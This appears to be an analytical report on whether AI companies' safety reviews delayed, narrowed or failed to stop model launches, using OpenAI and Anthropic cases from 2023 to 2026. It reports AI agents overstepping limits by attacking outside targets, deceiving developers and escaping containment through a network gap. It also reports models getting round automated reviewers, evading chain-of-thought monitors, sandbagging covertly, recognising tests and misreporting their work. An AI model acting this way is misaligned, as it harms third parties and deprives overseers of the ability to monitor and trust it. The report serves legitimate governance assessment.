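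OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers got access first, and vetted defenders were to get it later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits (demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw) under the normal safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

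However, the August review doesn't explain this whole gap, because OpenAI was already withholding this kind of help from ordinary users before Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, completed 5% of the same requests under its normal safeguards and 90% with Daybreak Blue. The clearer change for Astra was that vetted defenders had to wait while a smaller group tried the model.

The most noticeable addition for customers was monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the user did not want or authorise. The system reads the model's reasoning and actions when customers use Astra with tools, and it can pause or end a task. OpenAI does not apply it in one programming interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools together. For some requests through another interface, the system can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation. It also runs alongside the agent, so harm can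 occur before it intervenes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the monitoring as having a "significant compute cost", but the company published no figure. If the cost is real, it is useful evidence, because a company has little reason to pay for a safeguard on every customer's task just to look careful. An auditor could check the claim against computing budgets from before and after the launch.

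OpenAI also published safety results for Astra alongside those for GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran most of these tests without the safeguards that apply to customers' use.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prompts designed to get forbidden cyberattack help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked planted targets outside its task during very hard hacking tests | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
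| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, with customers' default rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious misbehaviour flag in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

These are large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't show what the review changed. To find that out, an assessor would need results for Astra as it stood on 6 August and as OpenAI released it. Some of the improvement certainly began earlier. OpenAI called Astra's better behaviour "the culmination of several long-running alignment workstreams", and it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. It would probably have published a favourable comparison even without a committee.

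Outside testing was less reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking tests where the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its task and attacked outside targets, including by sending malicious code to open-source projects and inventing identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so the institute could not say how far the results would apply to real systems.

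### The finding that did not hold the release

OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. If a model can do more without writing out its reasoning, or can control what it writes, the chain of thought becomes less useful for monitoring.

Astra had become better at both. When OpenAI gave models odd instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute estimated that Astra could solve maths problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty without written reasoning, up from under four minutes. OpenAI also told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading only the reasoning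 caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

OpenAI released Astra anyway, and it had serious reasons. It got most of these results by instructing the model to evade monitors. When it told Astra to sabotage OpenAI's own systems, a specialised monitor that could also see the model's actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI regards the model's own good behaviour as its main protection and monitoring as a second layer, and Astra had done better than its predecessor on behaviour tests.

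But those tests have the same weakness. Apollo Research, which had three days with a near-final version, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI therefore justified releasing a model whose reasoning had become harder to check partly with tests that the model often recognised as tests.

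A reviewer could reasonably have decided either way. To judge the Safety Advisory Group, an assessor needs to know whether the group considered the question, and the system card doesn't make this clear. The Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for how easy a model must be to monitor, so the group had no specific rule to apply. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not published the limit. The group may have weighed the problem and accepted it, or someone else may have decided that disclosure was enough.

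### Four explanations for the delay and the safeguards

The evidence suggests that the Hugging Face incident best explains the training pause and much of the new monitoring, and that the Preparedness Framework best explains the release delay and the extra limits on cybersecurity use. Government review and publicity explain much less.

The timing of the slowdown is evidence against the framework being its original cause. At Black Hat, OpenAI's staff were describing a slowdown before the company reached its conclusion about Critical capability on the night of 6 August, so the Critical warning fails a hoop test as an explanation of that slowdown. This fits OpenAI's own account that it paused training after the incident to make its training systems more secure. The incident also clearly affected the product. OpenAI based the customer monitoring on the internal system it had expanded after the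 break-in, and it designed the test with planted targets in response to what the agents had done.

The incident explains the release delay less well than the framework does. OpenAI had known about the break-in for more than two weeks before it announced that Astra would be delayed, and it made the announcement within a day of reaching its conclusion about Critical capability. The framework also better explains the limits on cybersecurity use. The agents in July misbehaved without any malicious user, so restricting which customers can use Astra to write exploits does little about that problem, but it directly addresses the misuse that the framework's cyber threshold covers.

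OpenAI responded differently to two problems in the same launch. It announced a delay and new controls when Astra appeared to cross a threshold in the framework. When the model became harder to monitor, a problem for which the framework has no threshold, OpenAI disclosed it and promised more research. The difference suggests that the written threshold mattered, although OpenAI may simply have considered the cyber risk more serious.

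The incident and Astra's capabilities are probably connected reasons for OpenAI's new safeguards, although OpenAI describes them as separate. A company that has just seen its own agents break into another business is likely to read "Critical" more strictly than it would have in June. There is some evidence that the framework can work without such an incident. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. But that example comes from OpenAI, and it doesn't show that OpenAI delayed any launch as a result.

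Government review fails a hoop test as the reason for the original delay, because OpenAI planned the delay before the government heard of it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the US government had asked for no changes after its review. The review was voluntary, and its terms expressly ruled out treating it as permission to launch. The European Commission can use its evaluation powers only once a model is on the market.

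The government could still have affected the timing. The administration briefed companies on its planned review process in the same week as the Critical warning, and OpenAI may have wanted to look cooperative. Brockman also had an interest in reporting a clean result. But OpenAI does not seem to have waited for every government tester. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how easily Astra could be monitored as an agent, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

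The publicity explanation is more tempting. OpenAI gave the news of 7 August to Axios before anyone else, and a warning that a model may be dangerously good at hacking is also an advertisement for its ability. Less than four weeks later the company launched it with the slogan quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.)

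A company would want people to know about its caution whether or not it acted for publicity, so the better test is whether OpenAI did anything that a publicity campaign would have avoided. It warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, kept vetted defenders waiting, and published a detailed account of how Astra could evade its monitors. It also reported that holding back training had caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Publicity alone doesn't easily explain these actions, though OpenAI is the only source for how much it lost by taking them.

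Another possible explanation, more mundane than the others, is that Astra wasn't finished. On 7 August OpenAI was still calling it an upcoming model and running new evaluations. If engineers already expected to need until early September, the safety work might have fitted into that time without delaying the launch. No public evidence rules this out, though it wouldn't explain the new safeguards.

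### The document that would settle it

Even if the framework caused the delay, the Safety Advisory Group may not have. Staff could have run the tests, recognised the threshold and told executives, who then followed the published rules without the group's advice. Or the group, which rules on capability thresholds, may have reached the 6 August conclusion itself. In its statement, OpenAI credits only its evaluations and "expert assessments".

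The most useful missing documents are the first version of the internal Safeguards Report that the Safety Advisory Group received and the group's reply to it. The system card contains only a public summary of the report, but the full report and the reply should exist because the framework requires such records.

They could show three different histories. If the first version proposed weaker monitoring or wider access and the group found this insufficient, the group changed the product. The reply would be nearly conclusive evidence of that, especially if it was dated before the change. If executives or engineers had already ordered every safeguard because of the Hugging Face incident, the group probably added little to this launch beyond its agreement. If the first version was already strict, its writers may have been anticipating the group's objections, and an assessor would have to ask them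 what they had expected the group to refuse.

OpenAI has a good reason to withhold the full report, which contains details that could help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the dates of the drafts or a list of the safeguards the group asked for. Because the framework had no standard for Critical safeguards, the group had unusual freedom to decide what was sufficient for Astra. The group's reply would show how it used that freedom, including whether it asked for any action on the decline in monitoring before the launch.

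## Launches that review delayed, narrowed or stopped

GPT-6 Astra is one of several models that companies have held back, citing safety. An assessor can ask the same six questions about each of the others: what the company had planned, what its review found, what changed, what the company gave up by making the change, who decided, and what else could explain the change. Companies usually publish what the review found and what changed, but they seldom say who decided.

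### OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025

On 11 July 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would delay its open-weight model, which it had planned to release the following week. He said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks late.

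In the tests that OpenAI later described, its researchers acted as attackers, retraining the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They then checked whether it reached the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The model card reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that it did not. The test suits an open-weight release, since anyone who downloads the weights can attempt the same retraining. But the results supported the original plan, and OpenAI did not report changing the models because of them, so the visible effect was on the release date.

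Safety may not explain the whole delay. A month earlier, Altman had moved the release from June to later in the summer, citing an unexpected research result. On the day of the July announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep improving its own. The dates of the retraining experiments would help distinguish between these explanations. If researchers had finished them by 11 July, the extra three weeks must have been for something else.

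### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with safeguards from AI Safety Level 3, a set of requirements in its safety framework. These safeguards were stricter than those it had used for any earlier model. Classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tighter security was meant to make the model's weights harder to steal.

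Anthropic had found that it could not rule out, as it had for previous models, that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need this protection. It had not established that the model was that dangerous. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the older, lighter safeguards. The comparison is useful because the two models had the same developer, launch date and audience. If Anthropic had only wanted to look responsible, it would probably have applied strict safeguards to both, so the difference suggests that the test results and the written threshold influenced the decision. Cost could also explain the difference, since classifiers cost more to run on a cheaper model that customers use more heavily.

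The launch went ahead, and the disadvantages for the company came afterwards. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a critic that the company's biological safeguards were so strict that biologists joked about them, and that rivals sometimes used them as a selling point against Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations. The company had found the model unusually good at discovering and exploiting software flaws, and wanted defenders to use it first. According to Constantin, Amodei said Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

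The delay was shorter than the four months between those dates, because every model needs some testing and preparation before it goes on sale. Anthropic has not published the date Mythos would otherwise have launched.

Amodei said Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. By that timeline, Anthropic kept Mythos from most customers for about half of the eight months before a rival came close. The competitive loss therefore looks considerable, although Anthropic is the source for both the start and end points of that calculation.

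The restriction could also have helped the company. Serving fewer customers saves computing power, which is expensive for a large model, and gives competitors fewer chances to copy the model's answers. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, recalled that OpenAI had said much the same about an early GPT model in 2019.

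Anthropic wrote in the Mythos system card that its safety framework had not required it to restrict the model, whereas a written rule had called for the safeguards on Opus 4. The decision to restrict Mythos anyway could reflect an influential risk governance body or a cautious chief executive, and the public account is compatible with both.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September training pause

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched on 3 September. Kobie cited reports that the new version was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always tell users what it had or hadn't done, and had trouble staying within the tasks people gave it. CBS News wrote in the headline of *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

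An assessor should ask where that bar came from. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception or for exceeding instructions. If OpenAI had written down an acceptable rate of such behaviour before testing the model, it stopped the release by applying a rule. If staff looked at the results and judged them too poor, another group of executives might have decided differently.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 over a problem outside its framework. This complicates the inference that the company acts mainly on risks its framework covers. The launch of GPT-6 Astra had suggested that inference, because OpenAI released the model although it was harder to monitor.

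Product quality is a plausible rival explanation, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets obstacles, which concerns usefulness as much as safety. OpenAI also had reason to worry about publicity, because its agents had recently breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. Withholding also meant giving up less than it might seem, since customers could go on using a model less than four weeks old.

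Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but could not tell how the company had reached it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

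OpenAI had meanwhile stopped training because an agent had reached an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's documents. On 20 September, the agent was working on a training task that involved searching when it found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send the chatbot questions. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while staff investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

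Under OpenAI's August monitoring rule, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a critical alert is false. Here they took two and a half hours, about five times as long, so either the rule didn't cover this alert or staff didn't follow it. The incident log should show which, and who gave the order to pause.

OpenAI's 11-day pause has a clearer cause than any other restraint described here, because it followed a specific breach and ended after specific repairs. That also makes it weak evidence of a governance body's influence, since engineers who find a flaw in a containment system would normally stop to fix it even without a committee. A governance body might have affected how long the pause lasted or how many models it covered, but OpenAI has published nothing on how it made those decisions.

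The pause may also have covered GPT-6.1 Astra. If it did, engineers could not have retrained the model in time for OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, and a problem they might have fixed in ten days became a reason to withhold it.

### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay describing several delays at Anthropic. His own words, quoted at length in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) and StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), describe three separate decisions, which news reports conflated. CyberScoop reported a six-week delay to the model's public release. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay to training, and Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release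 of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported a pause on releases.

| What Anthropic held back | Stated reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To improve the security of the weights and the quality of alignment | After at least six weeks, from November to January, or later if progress is poor |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were below the standard that more capable models need | When the classifiers improve; no date given |
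| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Not stated |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so a delay there reaches customers only months later, if at all. The pause on general release is the direct product decision. Amodei wrote that it had pushed back "some model launches", but he did not name the models, give their original dates or say how long the pause would last. It would be wrong to record this case as "a launch delayed by six weeks", because six weeks was the length of the pretraining delay.

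Amodei wrote that no safety incident prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic had acted "proactively". Three weeks earlier, on 10 November, the company had told investors that it had met its safety threshold for AI-accelerated research. Amodei didn't mention the threshold when he explained the delay, but the two may be related. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and faster research makes stolen weights more valuable and gives staff less time to find faults in a model.

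If reaching the threshold obliged Anthropic to raise its security before training a stronger model, then its safety framework caused the delay, and the word "proactively" understates the framework's influence. If Anthropic already met its own security requirements, executives chose to do more than the framework required. An assessor could find out which happened by comparing the security requirements that applied on 10 November with an internal review of whether Anthropic met them that day.

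Timing alone can't settle the matter, because Amodei said only that the decision was made "recently". Axios reported on employees' fears on 24 November, six days before the essay. If the delay began earlier that month, the report could not have caused it and could at most have affected when and how Anthropic made it public. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had already decided to hold back launches when its shares began trading on 19 November, and investors who bought that day would have good reason to ask.

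Anthropic had already been under pressure from critics. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day of the debut, and one speaker was a former employee who had resigned over safety. The delays may have been partly a response to these critics. They also fit Amodei's public argument since September, when he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models.

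### Decisions that name a governance body

The table separates the person or company that announced each decision from any risk governance body or officer with a documented part in it.

| Decision | Who announced or explained it | Documented part for a governance body or officer |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of OpenAI's open-weight model | Sam Altman | The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the later tests |
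| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | The framework gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, and later Dario Amodei | None named |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, with comments from Saachi Jain | None named |
| OpenAI's pause from 20 September | OpenAI | None named |
| Anthropic's three delays in November | Dario Amodei | None named |

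Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its safety framework, so Opus 4 is the only case in which published rules gave a risk officer a part in making the decision. OpenAI documented the Safety Advisory Group's view of the test results for the open-weight model, but not who had asked for the extra tests.

A committee's influence is harder to establish when the chief executive announces the decision. It is still possible, since chief executives announce most important decisions. Amodei had publicly argued for slowing down two months before Anthropic disclosed its delays, so he might well have ordered them even without a committee. Restraint that depends on one person's convictions can also end when that person changes their mind or leaves.

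The evidence would be much stronger if a chief executive had wanted to launch, a governance body had objected, and the company had waited. None of these cases is publicly known to fit that description. The closest hint is Zico Kolter's court testimony that OpenAI's board committee had "formally requested" delays. If an assessor could compare those requests with launch dates and with what executives wanted at the time, they would learn more about the committee from that comparison than from all six announcements.

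### Costly delay as evidence

Any company can say it puts safety first, whether or not it does. A delay can mean losing revenue, customers or a lead over competitors, so a company that only wants to look careful has less reason to accept one. A delay is therefore stronger evidence of care than a statement. Amodei relies on this argument. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

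The argument is sound to the extent that the company really loses something by waiting and loses more than it gains. Both conditions need checking, because the benefits of restraint can offset the loss in at least three ways.

One possible motive for a delay is reputation. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and the rise doesn't show why Anthropic acted, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be expensive. A delay is also partly an investment if it attracts researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) openly argues that safety helps with hiring. He wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why.

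To test the reputation explanation, an assessor can look for restraint that the company had no plan to publicise, such as limits on employees' use of a model, which customers would never notice. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese technology report, OpenAI announced its training pause on 29 September, nine days after the pause began. If image had been the main purpose, OpenAI would probably have announced the pause sooner and picked a less embarrassing cause than another escape.

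Security is a second benefit, and it overlaps with public safety. Anthropic said it delayed pretraining mainly to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. A company indifferent to the public would still want both, because the weights are valuable property and customers want models that do what they ask. Misuse classifiers, however, restrict paying customers to protect other people. The pause on general release, which Anthropic tied to those classifiers, is therefore better evidence of concern for the public than the pretraining delay, even though the latter sounds longer.

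The third benefit of a delay is that it can free computing power. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and now needed its chips for the later stages of training. If so, the "delay" would be a normal part of the training cycle. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that faking such a specific public claim would be risky because an employee would expose it. That risk gives some protection against false claims, though it depends on employees feeling safe enough to speak.

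Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, although one would expect a company short of chips to avoid safety measures that use them. Staff are also scarce, yet Nolan reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees from model-building teams to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. A pause between training runs would not easily explain reassignments on that scale. An auditor could confirm them from staff records, preferably six months later, to see whether the people had stayed.

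How much a delay hurts a company also depends on what its competitors are doing. RogerDearnaley, a third commenter on the post, noted that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems during the autumn. Anthropic's six-week delay did it less harm if its closest rival had just been delayed too. OpenAI, by contrast, describes its own pause as putting it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But it did so while asking for shared rules that would bind its competitors, which gave it a reason to stress the disadvantage.

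Neither company has published figures. To estimate what a delay cost, an assessor would need the revenue forecast made before the decision, the computing time reserved for the model, and the dates sales staff had given customers. Records of how the company used the extra weeks also matter. If Anthropic's security and alignment staff did nothing unusual between November and January, the stated reason for the delay would be hard to believe.

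Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of drawing general conclusions from such cases. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decisions forced by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see. A list of a company's sacrifices, like the one Amodei gave in October, leaves out the occasions when the company chose not to make them.

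A clearly expensive delay is more likely to be real restraint than display, but it shows only that someone with power took the risk seriously. That person may have sat on a committee, listened to one or ignored it. Crediting a governance body therefore also requires evidence of who asked for the delay and who resisted it.

### OpenAI's review gates

OpenAI's November 2026 rules could make it easier to find evidence that review delayed, narrowed or stopped a launch. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employees and another before it moves from employees to the public, and someone has to make a decision at each one. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company is prepared to stop training or cancel a release if the safety evidence is insufficient.

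OpenAI's gate before employee use may matter most, because a model that passes it can reach the company's internal Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before that point, OpenAI runs tests that include replays of past coding work, and it installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that customers will get. Outsiders see none of this, so they wouldn't know that a model had been held at this gate unless OpenAI disclosed it.

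The rules are less clear about who operates the gates. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them, but OpenAI does not say that either must approve them. Requiring a model to pass also implies that it cannot proceed without a review, yet Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework lets the chief executive decide without the group's recommendation. The two rules are compatible if somebody else conducts the review or if the chief executive's decision counts as passing it, though in the second case the gate would add paperwork but no check.

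OpenAI has proposed stricter rules for training runs. Under the guidelines it published in September, several senior managers should review a run's safety documentation, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家 lists these managers as the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for a run should also be judged in their performance reviews on its safety documentation and any incidents. Individual vetoes are stronger than a committee vote because one person can stop the run. They are useful only if managers can use them without harming their careers, and at least two of the three positions are held by people whose work depends on training new models.

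The Safety Advisory Group has one power that is more than advisory. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree about publishing it, the group decides. A list of those proposals and their outcomes would show how the group acts when it makes the decision itself.

OpenAI has also built a central control system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes stopping technically easy, but on 20 September most of the time passed between the alert and the end of the job. A faster system would shorten only the part of that interval after someone decided to stop the job.

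To check whether the approval gates are enforced, an assessor should start with computer access logs, which are harder to alter afterwards than meeting minutes. The logs should show when employees or customers first had access to each model since November. If anyone had access to a model before its approval date, the gate was not enforced. The pass criteria should be dated before the test results, since otherwise staff could have set the criteria to fit the model. OpenAI should also be able to list every waiver and conditional pass, and who granted each one.

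A clean log could also come from reviewers who approve everything. The strongest evidence would be a set of records about a model that failed review: a dated plan to move it to the next stage, a written finding that its safeguards were inadequate, and access logs showing that it did not advance until someone fixed the problem. A count of reviews can't replace these records. The GPT-6.1 Astra case may already provide some of this evidence, although OpenAI withheld the model seven weeks before publishing the rules. The file on the model should show whether employees were using it when OpenAI found the deception, what standard it failed, and whether a reviewer, an engineer or an executive first proposed withholding it.

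## Launches that went ahead without review or against advice

Failed reviews tend to leave more public evidence than successful ones, because people who lost an argument inside a company have a reason to talk about it. Former employees have described launches where the company skipped the safety review and others where it rushed the review. An assessor should work out what kind of failure an account describes before drawing conclusions from it.

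### Four kinds of failure

| What went wrong | Traces it leaves | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody consulted the body | Users had access before any approval date, and the body has no file on the launch | Technical controls that block a release until someone records an approval |
| The company consulted the body too late, or misinformed it | A submission dated just before the launch, or one that doesn't match the test results | A minimum review period, and direct contact between the body and the testers |
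| Decision-makers overruled the body | A recorded objection, followed by a launch | A stronger formal right to stop launches, or a duty to report each override to the board |
| The body approved what it should have stopped | Signatures, and perhaps no objection at all | Stricter standards, or different reviewers |

Each failure needs its own remedy. A veto doesn't help a committee that never hears about a launch, and an extra month of testing won't change the decision of reviewers whose standard is too lenient. Mistaken approval is the hardest to detect because a fully signed file looks like successful oversight.

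Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, partly because its former executives testified under oath in a lawsuit. The number of cases is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's record is worse than its competitors'. The cases also can't show how often reviews fail, because the public learned of them only through leaks, litigation or visible product failures.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new models. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its later use in other products. Before publishing this statement, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval.

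Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, first made this public in June 2024. He told the New York Times, in an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

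Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft at first disputed it. In the first version of the article, carried by the NZ Herald, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft had denied Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. The New York Times later changed its text to say that Shaw had "initially denied" the claims, and Microsoft eventually confirmed the GPT-4 test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

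In 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. She was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company, its leaders and Microsoft for allegedly betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in April, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) explains. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

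Campbell's distinction is useful because a company can defend a skipped review by pointing out that nothing terrible happened. The product may have been safe, but that doesn't show whether the company would have noticed a more dangerous one without a review.

It is less clear who was at fault. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, OpenAI's staff could object but not prevent the test, because their partner already had the model. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* describes a similar warning about the main launch, in which OpenAI urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a slower Bing, which competed with ChatGPT. In either case, an assessor who examines a company's launch approvals should also check its partner contracts and whether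 a partner can release a model before the company's own reviewers have finished.

Outsiders could see the chatbot at the time, but they could not see that its approval was missing. Microsoft was testing it publicly in November 2022, and its problems were already evident, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Semafor found complaints on a public support forum, including one from a user who thought the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". A customer service representative there did not seem to know what the users were talking about. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, later said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

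Those posts could not have shown which model was involved. Microsoft had been using the code name Sydney for several years, so a strange answer from a chatbot calling itself Sydney did not prove that it was running GPT-4. To confirm the model, an outsider would have needed deployment records or an employee willing to talk.

OpenAI's nonprofit board didn't know about the test either. Sam Altman had not told the directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and TechCrunch describes this as one of the red flags that led them to dismiss him in November 2023. Employees sided with Altman, who soon returned, and the directors who had opposed him stepped down. Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified at the trial that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). That suggests some improvement, but Toner did not attribute it to the episode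 in India.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

A company can also avoid a review by deciding that its rules don't require one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said, "No." *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

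Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board, according to Peters (2026) in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. The review did take place, so the case is a near miss.

Murati's testimony is strong evidence of what she heard and did, but weaker evidence of what Altman knew. He might have misunderstood his lawyer, and OpenAI has played the matter down. Murati now runs a rival company, and Musk's lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility, so they had reason to choose its most damaging parts. But she also criticised the board for dismissing Altman, saying that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", so it is harder to dismiss her as simply hostile. Messages that Altman, Murati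 and Kwon exchanged at the time would be better evidence than their memories.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have detected this in 2023. An auditor who later asked for the safety board's file on GPT-4 Turbo would have found the required review, but no sign that it happened only because one executive double-checked what another had told her. Assessors should therefore also ask about every proposal to exempt a product from review, including those that failed. Under OpenAI's current rules, the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, but that would prevent a repeat only if someone brought the case to the group.

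### What OpenAI's directors heard about GPT-4

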